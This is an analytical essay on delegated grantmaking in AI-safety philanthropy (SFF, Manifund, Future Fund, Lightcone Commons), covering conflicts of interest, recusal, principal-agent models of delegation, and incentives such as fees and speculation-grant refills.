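Mowshowitz concluded that effective altruism had largely captured the round, even though SFF has no formal connection with the movement. Most of the money went to organisations whose applications used the movement's branding. That share doesn't prove capture in the sense used here, because such organisations may also have submitted most of the good applications. But he also wrote that usually one person looked into an organisation, for not many hours, and that recommenders relied heavily on impressions they already had. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure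 grants on this basis.

He praised the care his colleagues took and did not accuse them of dishonesty. Busy people who share acquaintances can favour them without meaning to, because those are the applicants they know most about.

In 2021 the panel had more money than projects it could easily recognise as good, and any recommender who controlled the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly had to seem good enough, and a familiar name helped with that. By 2024 and 2025, Mowshowitz was finding plenty of worthy applicants. Personal ties could matter less as a result, since funding a mediocre friend now means turning down somebody better. They could also matter more, because a recommender with 200 applications to skim may open the ones whose names she knows.

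### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2021, SFF recommenders declared conflicts of interest before the first meeting, and the group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the organisation and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone and the Median Foundation. He thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, but noted that recusal matters less in the S-process than it would in a vote, because other recommenders often fill the gap.

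A more prominent overlap came in 2025. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were two of the six recommenders on the Main Track. MIRI, which warns against building superintelligent AI, applied in the same round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a recommendation of $1,607,000 for it. Of this, $46,000 came from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track.

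Most of the money was conditional. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of it only by raising the same amount elsewhere by the end of 2025. The other $215,000 equals the speculation grant SFF had already awarded MIRI, so the main round added no unconditional money.

The figures count against the crudest suspicion, that Bourgon and Soares voted their own institute a large grant. Neither sat on the Freedom Track, and the other four members of the Main Track could have supplied the whole $46,000. But the small sum doesn't prove that the two stepped aside, because six of the eight organisations that got at least $500,000 from the Freedom Track got less than $50,000 from the Main Track.

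| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $34,000 | $538,000 |
| Medronho | $37,000 | $527,000 |
| Encode AI | $12,000 | $504,000 |

MIRI's split is therefore not unusual. Main Track members may have valued these organisations less, or may have left them to another track that was already funding them.

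The figures also can't show what people told one another. If the 2021 rule still applied, Bourgon and Soares were allowed to answer questions about MIRI, and a recommender who had spent months working with them might find it awkward to turn MIRI down. *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), a guide to conflicts of interest, lists such awkwardness among the things a policy should consider, but none of this is evidence that it happened here.

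Even the size of the overlap depends on how one counts. SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the Main Track, and planned to pay half of the total to MIRI. If MIRI only passes that money on to the researchers, it hardly counts as support for MIRI.

SFF could answer most of these questions by publishing which recommenders recused themselves from which applications. Recommenders could answer some themselves, because SFF lets them publish their own curves as long as they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. Anonymity is a bigger obstacle. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 withheld their names, including one of the three on the Freedom Track, so outsiders can't check whether everyone behind MIRI's $1.56 million was independent of MIRI.

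### Rules for people who decide alone

Manifund and the Future Fund relied on staff to examine conflicts after a regrantor had recommended a grant.

| Programme | What happens when a delegate has a conflict | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| SFF in 2021 | Other recommenders vote on it, and a conflicted one can't fund the applicant | Names of recommenders who agree to publication |
| Manifund | The grant can go ahead after closer scrutiny, even to the regrantor's own project | The regrantor, the recipient and usually the reasons |
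| Future Fund | Staff screened each recommendation for conflicts | The recipient of a public grant, but not who chose it |

In the Future Fund's announcement, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead asked regrantors to use their networks and to look for easy ways to support people in them. The fund therefore encouraged the ties that its staff had to screen, and outsiders couldn't check the screening. Manifund reserves the right to veto any grant but says it strongly defers to regrantors. Its main protection is making grants public, which is how critics learned that Dan Hendrycks had funded the centre he directs.

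*COI policies for grantmakers* quotes an unnamed programme that let people propose grants to friends, co-workers, employees and themselves, subject to closer screening, with romantic partners as the main exception. This is very lenient by ordinary workplace standards, but the guide points out that ordinary policies deal with problems like a contract for your brother's company, not with a community where everyone sees you as someone who can give money to them and their friends. It suggests that grantmakers disclose friendships, recuse themselves from decisions involving closer relationships and avoid dating people they have funded.

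An early draft of a policy for the LTFF set out how close a relationship had to be before a fund manager would have to disclose it or recuse herself. She would have to disclose a friend she spent about four hours a month with, alone or in small groups, or a joint project that involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours' work. She would have to recuse herself from decisions involving close family, current partners and anyone she had been in a relationship with during the past year. She would have to disclose a housemate, but not recuse herself.

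Several commenters thought this was too lax. The manager who wrote the draft replied that often only one or two people on the fund understood a project well enough to assess it, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The manager argued that if they stepped aside, the grant would probably not happen, and applicants would learn to avoid the people best able to judge them. A critic answered that a manager who steps aside can still share what she knows with the others, who will then have to look more closely themselves.

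That compromise is sensible but imperfect, because the colleagues still have to decide how much to discount a friend's favourable report. Li described the same difficulty at the NIH, where it is hard to get experts' information without also getting their preferences.

In the earlier example, recusal can lower the share of grants that are good. If the regrantor passes her 50 acquaintances to a colleague who knows none of them, the colleague funds 19, seven of them good. The regrantor would have funded 13, nine of them good. Even if she also did seven favours, 46% of her grants to acquaintances would be good, compared with 37% of her colleague's. Recusal raises the share only if she would otherwise do more than 12 favours, or about one for every honest grant. The result depends on how much better she judges people she knows, but it explains why a donor might tolerate some favouritism. A donor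 who worries about scandal, or about outsiders who give up, might still prefer recusal.

### When grantees become regrantors

People from funded projects also go on to choose grants. Manifund names three 2025 regrantors who came from organisations or projects it had supported: Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Its candidates for 2026 also include Jesse Hoogland, Rob Long, Jordan Schneider and Joseph Bloom, who all received early funding through the programme. Manifund thinks this is a good way for its network to grow, because successful founders often recognise other good founders and know many promising people.

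This could be a reward for merit. Somebody who turned a small grant into a respected organisation has shown good judgement, at least about their own project. But past regrantors also decided who got the chance to show that judgement. Someone equally able whom no regrantor knew in 2023 could not become a successful grantee, and so was less likely to get a budget in 2026. The clearest warning sign would be money flowing from former grantees back to the organisations of the regrantors who first funded them. Manifund publishes the names of both regrantors and grantees, so anyone can look for this.

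Manifund also discloses some of its own ties. It mentions candidate Rachel Weinberg's marriage to Austin Chen, and jokes that it may be biased about Linchuan Zhang because he made an early grant to Manifold Markets. Readers can discount its praise for these ties, but they can't tell from the disclosures how much to discount it.

### In a small field everyone knows someone

Defenders of these practices reply that personal ties are unavoidable in such a small field. Open Philanthropy similarly said that, in its search for rare successes, it wanted specialists with strong connections, accepted that some would be friends with the best candidates for grants, and did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.

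A rough calculation supports part of this reply. By Marcus Abramovitch's rough count, about 1,400 people work on AI safety full-time. If each of SFF's twelve recommenders knows 140 of them, independently of the others, a given applicant has a 72% chance of knowing at least one recommender. A rule against all ties would then exclude most of the field.

But recusal doesn't require such a rule. The average applicant in this example knows 1.2 of the twelve recommenders, which leaves almost eleven who can judge the application. The small field is therefore a good argument against banning applicants with ties, but a weak one against asking individual recommenders to step aside. The case against recusal is stronger at Manifund, where a regrantor who steps aside may leave nobody else interested, and for famous organisations, whose staff may know nearly the whole panel.

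Disclosure is less disruptive than recusal, but if a recommender in a small field reports every friend, housemate and former colleague, the donor gets a long list and can't tell which ties matter. The guide suggests rating ties by level, such as "moderate" for housemates and co-workers and "high" for partners and close family. It also suggests that a grantmaker could step aside without explaining why, which protects her privacy but leaves outsiders with less to check.

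Open applications help people who would otherwise never meet a delegate, but they don't remove the advantage of knowing what delegates like to read. Mowshowitz published his advice partly for this reason. The Future Fund's open call still attracted mostly people already in its circles. A donor who wants outsiders to apply probably has to advertise where those outsiders work.

Regularly replacing recommenders keeps any one person's friends from benefiting for long. SFF says it brings in new recommenders every year, but turnover has been uneven. Three Main Track recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) were not among those named in 2025. All three people named from the smaller tracks returned, including Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on the Freedom Track, so at least two of the three people on the panel that directed $14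 million in 2025 had served the year before.

New recommenders make more mistakes, and recommending takes time from their other work. *Top Researchers on Committees* reports that evaluators in Italy lost about 20% of a typical year's publications by serving two years on a promotion committee. SFF's official 30 hours is much less work, so inexperience is probably the bigger problem there. Rotation also does little if the newcomers belong to the same circle as the people they replace. In 2021 Tallinn chose the final panel partly at random, which made it harder to know whom to befriend, but he had drawn up the list of candidates himself.

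A donor can look outside that circle for delegates who still know the subject. A computer security expert or a statistician, for example, may understand many AI safety projects without knowing the applicants. If the loss of inside knowledge is as small as at the NIH, the donor could reasonably give such people part of her budget. But finding them takes effort. Manifund wrote that its 2026 list could use more people with contacts in other fields, countries, organisations and age groups. The only candidate it put under that heading was a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Weinberg is a senior programme manager.

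## What keeps delegates acting as the donor would wish?

Even a delegate with no friends among the applicants can have different aims from the donor's. He may care more about his own research field, prefer grants that make him look perceptive, or skip the dull work of checking a budget. This is a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal (the donor) relies on a better-informed agent (the delegate) whose aims differ somewhat from her own. She can limit his choices or reward him for choosing well, but a badly designed limit or reward can make his choices worse.

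### When a biased expert is worth having

Suppose the right grant for each of a group of projects is equally likely to be any amount up to $200,000, and the donor can't tell the projects apart. Her loss on each project is the square of the distance between the grant and the right amount, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Without help, the best she can do is give every project the average, $100,000. Her expected loss is then *s*², the variance of the right amounts. A delegate knows the right amount for every project but always gives *b* more than the donor would want, which costs her *b*². Delegation therefore pays when

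*b*² < *s*².

With amounts in thousands of dollars, *s*² is about 3,333. If the delegate always gives $30,000 too much, the donor's loss is 900, about a quarter of that. She should delegate unless his bias is larger than about $58,000.

Few delegates know the right amount exactly. If the delegate's estimates are typically wrong by *e*, and these errors are unrelated to his bias, the donor loses *b*² + *e*². With a regrantor who has the same $30,000 bias and whose hurried estimates are typically wrong by $50,000, her loss would be 3,400, slightly more than if she gave everyone $100,000. The donor can therefore accept more bias from a delegate who knows the subject well than from one who is guessing.

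Rich donors often choose loyalty over knowledge. In a 2026 conversation that Chen published, Habryka said they tend to look for somebody they already know well, because they need to be sure he won't take some of the money for himself. A loyal friend may have almost no bias, but if he knows no more about AI safety than the donor, she still loses *s*².

A donor sometimes does better with a delegate who doesn't share her opinions. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models delegation when learning takes effort. In the model, the principal does best with an agent who is less sure than she is about which option is best, because he will consider more options. A donor who strongly expects interpretability to work might therefore prefer a delegate with an open mind about it, since one as confident as she is may see no point in looking at anything else.

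### Limiting the choice

Economists often trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). Holmström studied a principal who decides which choices to permit and then lets a better-informed agent pick one. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used this approach to explain why managers face spending caps.

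In the example, the best cap on a grant is $170,000. Projects that deserve less than $140,000 still get $30,000 too much. Those that deserve between $140,000 and $200,000 all get $170,000, which is right on average. The donor's expected loss falls from 900 to 720. When a project deserves the full $200,000, she and the delegate would both like to exceed the cap, but if she raised it, he would also give more to projects that deserved less.

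A fixed budget can work better than a cap on each grant. Suppose the delegate must divide exactly $1 million among ten of these projects. He would still like to give each of them $30,000 extra, but he can't raise one grant without cutting another, so this bias doesn't affect how he divides the money. The donor's expected loss falls to about 333 per project, all because she doesn't know how much the ten deserve in total. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* similarly finds that linking two decisions can leave an agent useful freedom. A regrantor's budget counteracts only a bias that is the same for every project. It doesn't stop him from moving money towards his friends or his own field.

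The donor also has to set limits without knowing how biased the delegate is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent could have, and recommends setting the rule as if the agent had that bias, to protect her in the worst case. In the example, this caution has little downside, since the donor would lose only 45 under the $170,000 cap if the delegate had no bias.

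Caps don't help if the delegate wants as much as possible for a project regardless of its merit. He would give the maximum every time, so the donor would gain nothing from his knowledge. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies agents like this and finds a case for letting them make proposals that the principal can accept or reject.

But an agent who expects the principal to veto his choices has less reason to find things out, as the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Suppose a regrantor with full control would work hard enough to find a project 80% of the time, and three-quarters of his finds would be good for the donor. If staff veto the bad quarter, the work is worth a quarter less to him, and he may find a project only 60% of the time. The donor then gets a good project 45% of the time instead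 of 60%. The veto is worth having only if a bad project, including the wasted grant, harms her at least three-quarters as much as a good one benefits her. This is another reason to reserve vetoes for harmful projects. Manifund gives donors no veto over their regrantors' grants, because it thinks the extra coordination would take everyone's time without meaningfully improving the choices.

New limits are especially discouraging to delegates who have already done the work. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect money. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million, and said this had pushed him to build his own platform. His account is that of a competitor, but if it is right, a delegate who had spent days assessing one of those organisations had good reason to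 do less next time.

### What the donor never sees

A donor with a veto can judge only the projects that the delegate shows her. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied a principal who can check the project an agent picks but doesn't know what else was available. *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by their work, gives a simple example in which the principal can accept only one of two projects.

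| Project | Chance that it is available | Value to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 9 | 10 |
| B | 70% | 7 | 100 |

If the principal accepts anything, the agent always proposes A and she gets 10. If she refuses A, he proposes B whenever it is available and she gets 70 on average, so she does better by ruling out a project that would have done her some good. She could raise her average to about 72 by accepting A at random three times in four. The agent would then expect 6.75 from proposing A, less than the 7 he gets from B, so he would propose A only when B was unavailable.

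The Future Fund's reluctance to approve grants to established effective altruism organisations had the same effect as refusing A. A regrantor can support a famous organisation with little work or risk to his reputation, while finding an unknown law student takes effort. The fund gave regrantors a reason to make that effort, though it probably missed some good grants to established groups. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* notes that some economists let the principal make certain choices more burdensome instead of forbidding them. A donor could do this by asking for a longer justification when a regrantor wants to fund an organisation that already has a large funder.

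Habryka predicts that many Anthropic employees will find within a year or two that their advisers never showed them a large number of grants, for fear that the donors would think them weird. He was planning to compete with those advisers for donors, but his prediction fits the theory, because an adviser who depends on a donor's confidence has little to gain from showing her a project that may alarm her. Lightcone Commons gives donors access to every application, which helps those who have time to read them.

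### Why charity is harder than business

AI safety research usually has no customers whose refusal to buy would reveal a bad grant. The people a project is meant to protect won't know if it helped to prevent a catastrophe, and can't complain if it achieved nothing. The grantee knows more about the work than anyone else, but has no reason to tell the donor that the grant was a mistake. The results also come too late to help the donor choose next year's delegates, as happened with Timaeus.

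Some charities can test the value of their work as businesses do, by charging for it. Chen was pleased when effective altruism conferences began charging for tickets, because the price gives at least some measure of their value to attendees. Manifund also encourages donors to pay for specified results, and gives the example of a $10,000 agreement to buy three long essays from a magazine. Neither method works well for research whose value nobody can judge on delivery.

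Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for measurable tasks draw a delegate's effort away from other tasks, so a flat salary can be better. A donor can easily count a regrantor's grants and check how quickly he made them, but she can't easily tell whether he spent ten hours investigating a grant and found a good reason not to make it.

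### Payment by volume, payment by commission

The Future Fund based regrantors' pay on the "quality and volume" of their grantmaking. Volume is easy to measure, but in a six-month programme staff could judge quality by little more than first impressions. A regrantor who had found three good projects had a reason to add a fourth that was only passable, and the time limit added to the pressure to spend. Some pressure may have been useful, because many regrantors were slow to make any grants. But their inactivity also suggests that the pay was too weak an incentive for people busy with other work.

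Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. When a commenter suggested paying them, Manifund replied that the details were tricky, and it had doubts about the Future Fund's payment scheme. Each obvious method has a flaw. A regrantor paid per grant can split one large grant into three, one paid by the hour can take longer, and one paid a percentage of the money granted can make larger grants.

Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money that donors direct through them and keeps another 3% for itself. If seven evaluators shared a $20 million first round equally, each would earn about $57,000. An evaluator who worked only the 60 to 80 hours that Habryka expects as a minimum from a newcomer would then earn at least $700 an hour. Some would earn much less, because donors choose whom to follow, can fund projects directly and may pay lower fees on large sums.

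The fee is the same whichever project an evaluator recommends, so it gives evaluators no reason to prefer one applicant to another. But it rewards them for persuading donors to trust them with more money. Careful reasoning can persuade donors, but so can fame, confidence or agreeing with what they already think. *Lightcone Commons* warns evaluators who avoid discussion that they will probably direct less money, although they may judge projects just as well.

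The fee also discourages an evaluator from telling donors to wait. If he thinks the round has too few good projects and advises a donor to hold back $1 million she would have given through him, he loses $20,000. This is realistic, since SFF's panel had more money in 2021 than its members wanted to spend.

The donor's main protection is that she decides last. Habryka told Chen that a donor disappointed by the recommenders' reasoning can give $200,000 instead of $2 million, or nothing. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes SFF in other ways but agrees that its process keeps grants responsive to the donors' views. But this protection works only if the donor can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, which may be hard for her because she delegated to people who knew more than she did.

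Evaluators may have reasons besides money to seek influence. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz observes that in a 30-hour task he might allocate sums that rival his lifetime earnings, and that he could always spend more time trying to steer more of the money. He worries that the new platform might damage his judgement, though SFF did not. He reminds himself that people trust him with this work because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them.

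### Larger budgets, and the regrantor's own money

Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed raising the budgets of regrantors who perform well, partly to encourage good grants and partly to give each regrantor a measurable record. But comparing two regrantors is even harder than comparing two programmes, because each person makes so few grants. Suppose two regrantors make ten grants each, one with a hit rate of 10% and the other 5%. Even if the donor could recognise every hit at once, the better regrantor would have more hits less than half the time. They would tie about 35% of the time, and the weaker one would have more hits about 18% of the time.

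In practice, the donor has to set the regrantor's next budget before most hits are visible, so she relies on whether the grants seem sensible. A regrantor who wants a larger budget therefore has reason to choose projects that look good within a year. A larger budget also motivates only regrantors who want one, and an unpaid regrantor with a full-time job may not want the extra work.

Public explanations at least let the donor judge a regrantor's reasoning in the meantime. The track records Manifund wants to establish this way can also affect a regrantor's career. Manifund points out that Joel Becker began as a regrantor in 2023 and had joined METR's technical staff by 2025. It presents this as a way of developing talent, but regrantors who hope for similar jobs have a reason to please likely employers as well as the donor. They may therefore avoid grants they believe in but would be embarrassed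 to defend.

A regrantor who adds her own money to the budget shows that she cares, and she may choose more carefully, which reduces *e*. But she doesn't have the financial incentive of an investor, who gets his money back with a profit if he chooses well, because a philanthropist never gets a grant back, whether it succeeds or fails. Contributing also doesn't bring her aims closer to those of another donor to the same budget, so *b* stays the same. An employee of an AI company, for example, might give generously and still be reluctant to fund a campaign against her employer.

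A donor could ask each regrantor to pay a tenth of every grant. A $10,000 favour to a friend would then cost the regrantor $1,000, which might be enough to stop it. But the rule would hardly deter someone with millions in Anthropic shares, and it would exclude many students and independent researchers, who may know more about small projects that need money.

When regrantors invest in companies instead of making grants, good choices can bring money back to their Manifund accounts. JueYan Zhang, for example, arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon. A regrantor whose $100,000 investment triples has $300,000 for new projects, while one who pays $100,000 for an important research result has none of that money left. This is the kind of imbalance Holmström and Milgrom described, because profit is easy to measure and safety is not. Over time, control of the money would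 pass to people who are good at picking profitable companies.

### How speculation grants refill a budget

SFF has the most developed system for adjusting budgets. According to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF chose about 20 volunteers in 2022 and gave them a combined budget of about $4 million for fast grants. By February 2025, there were about 40 of these "speculators", with about $20 million between them. Each can approve a grant alone, and the next S-process round determines how much of that money is restored to the speculator's budget.

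SFF explains the method with an imaginary speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant, and her budget falls to $150,000. When the next round produces a recommended total for the institute, Tallinn pays only the part above $50,000, because the institute already has that $50,000.

The software then uses the recommenders' curves to value Alice's grant against the most valuable dollar in the round. Suppose her $50,000 was worth as much as 33,000 of those best dollars. Tallinn decides how much to spend on refilling all the speculators' budgets, and SFF divides this among them in proportion to the value of their grants. If speculators get $3 for each of the best dollars, Alice gets $99,000 and her budget grows to $249,000. If she is also a recommender, the software leaves out her own valuations.

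At that rate, a speculator gains whenever the panel values each dollar of her grant at more than a third of the round's best dollar. If Tallinn spent only $1 for each of the best dollars, even a perfect grant would only restore the speculator's budget. Speculators also compete for the same refill money, so Alice's share falls if the others choose better, even if the quality of her own grant stays the same.

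Lightcone Commons uses a simpler rule for its direct grants. When a delegate pays a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the delegate's budget.

| Award in the next round | Goes to the delegate's budget | Goes to the project | Project's total, with the early grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
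| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Habryka also encourages donors to raise a delegate's budget when the delegate's grants rate highly in the round, and to repay part of a grant that almost qualified.

Both systems let a project start work months before the round ends. They also limit the damage a poor delegate can do, because delegates' budgets shrink when the panel dislikes their choices. A speculation grant also guarantees that SFF's panel will consider the project.

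### Predicting the panel

If a round awards a project at least $10,000, the project ends up with as much as it would have had without the early grant. The delegate has brought the money forward, and he gets his whole budget back. If the round awards nothing, he has funded something the panel would have missed, and he gets nothing back. The system therefore favours delegates who agree with the panel, although a donor who gives individuals their own budgets presumably wants some grants a panel wouldn't make.

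Suppose a delegate starts with $100,000 and spends whatever comes back. He will eventually direct $1 million if he funds safe projects that the round repays 90% of the time, but only $125,000 if he funds odd ones that it repays 20% of the time. In both cases, exactly $100,000 goes to projects that the round wouldn't have funded, because that is the part he never gets back. The rest goes to projects that the round would have funded anyway, which just get their money earlier.

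| | Safe projects | Odd projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total the delegate directs | $1,000,000 | $125,000 |
| Money the round would have given anyway | $900,000 | $25,000 |
| Money the round would not have given | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value added, if a dollar to an odd project is worth three to a safe one and early money is worth a tenth more | 190,000 | 307,500 |

Under these assumptions, the odd projects add more value, but judging the delegate by how much money he directed would make the safe ones look eight times as successful. If early money were worth a third more, because projects would otherwise lose their staff, the safe projects would add more value instead. A delegate who picks odd projects badly still deserves to lose his budget.

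SFF acknowledges the incentive and tells speculators that the best way to increase their budget is to make grants the next round's panel will value highly. It still leaves them free to fund things the panel probably won't like, and a speculator with strong convictions may do so and accept a smaller budget. Over several rounds, though, more of the money will go to speculators who share the panel's taste.

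That is a good outcome if the panel's taste is close to the donor's aim. Tallinn's curves determine how much each recommender's opinion counts, so the refills partly reflect his views. But they also reflect the opinions of people who may have spent half an hour on a project and who judge it only a few months after the grant. The panel can see whether the project still looks promising, but usually not whether it worked.

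A donor who wants delegates to disagree with the panel needs to reward something besides the panel's approval. She could refill part of every budget regardless of the round's outcome and hold back another part for three years, then award it based on independent evaluations of what the projects produced. Speculators who stayed that long would have a reason to fund projects they expected the panel to underrate. But some would leave before the second payment, and SFF would have to follow its grantees, which it generally doesn't do.
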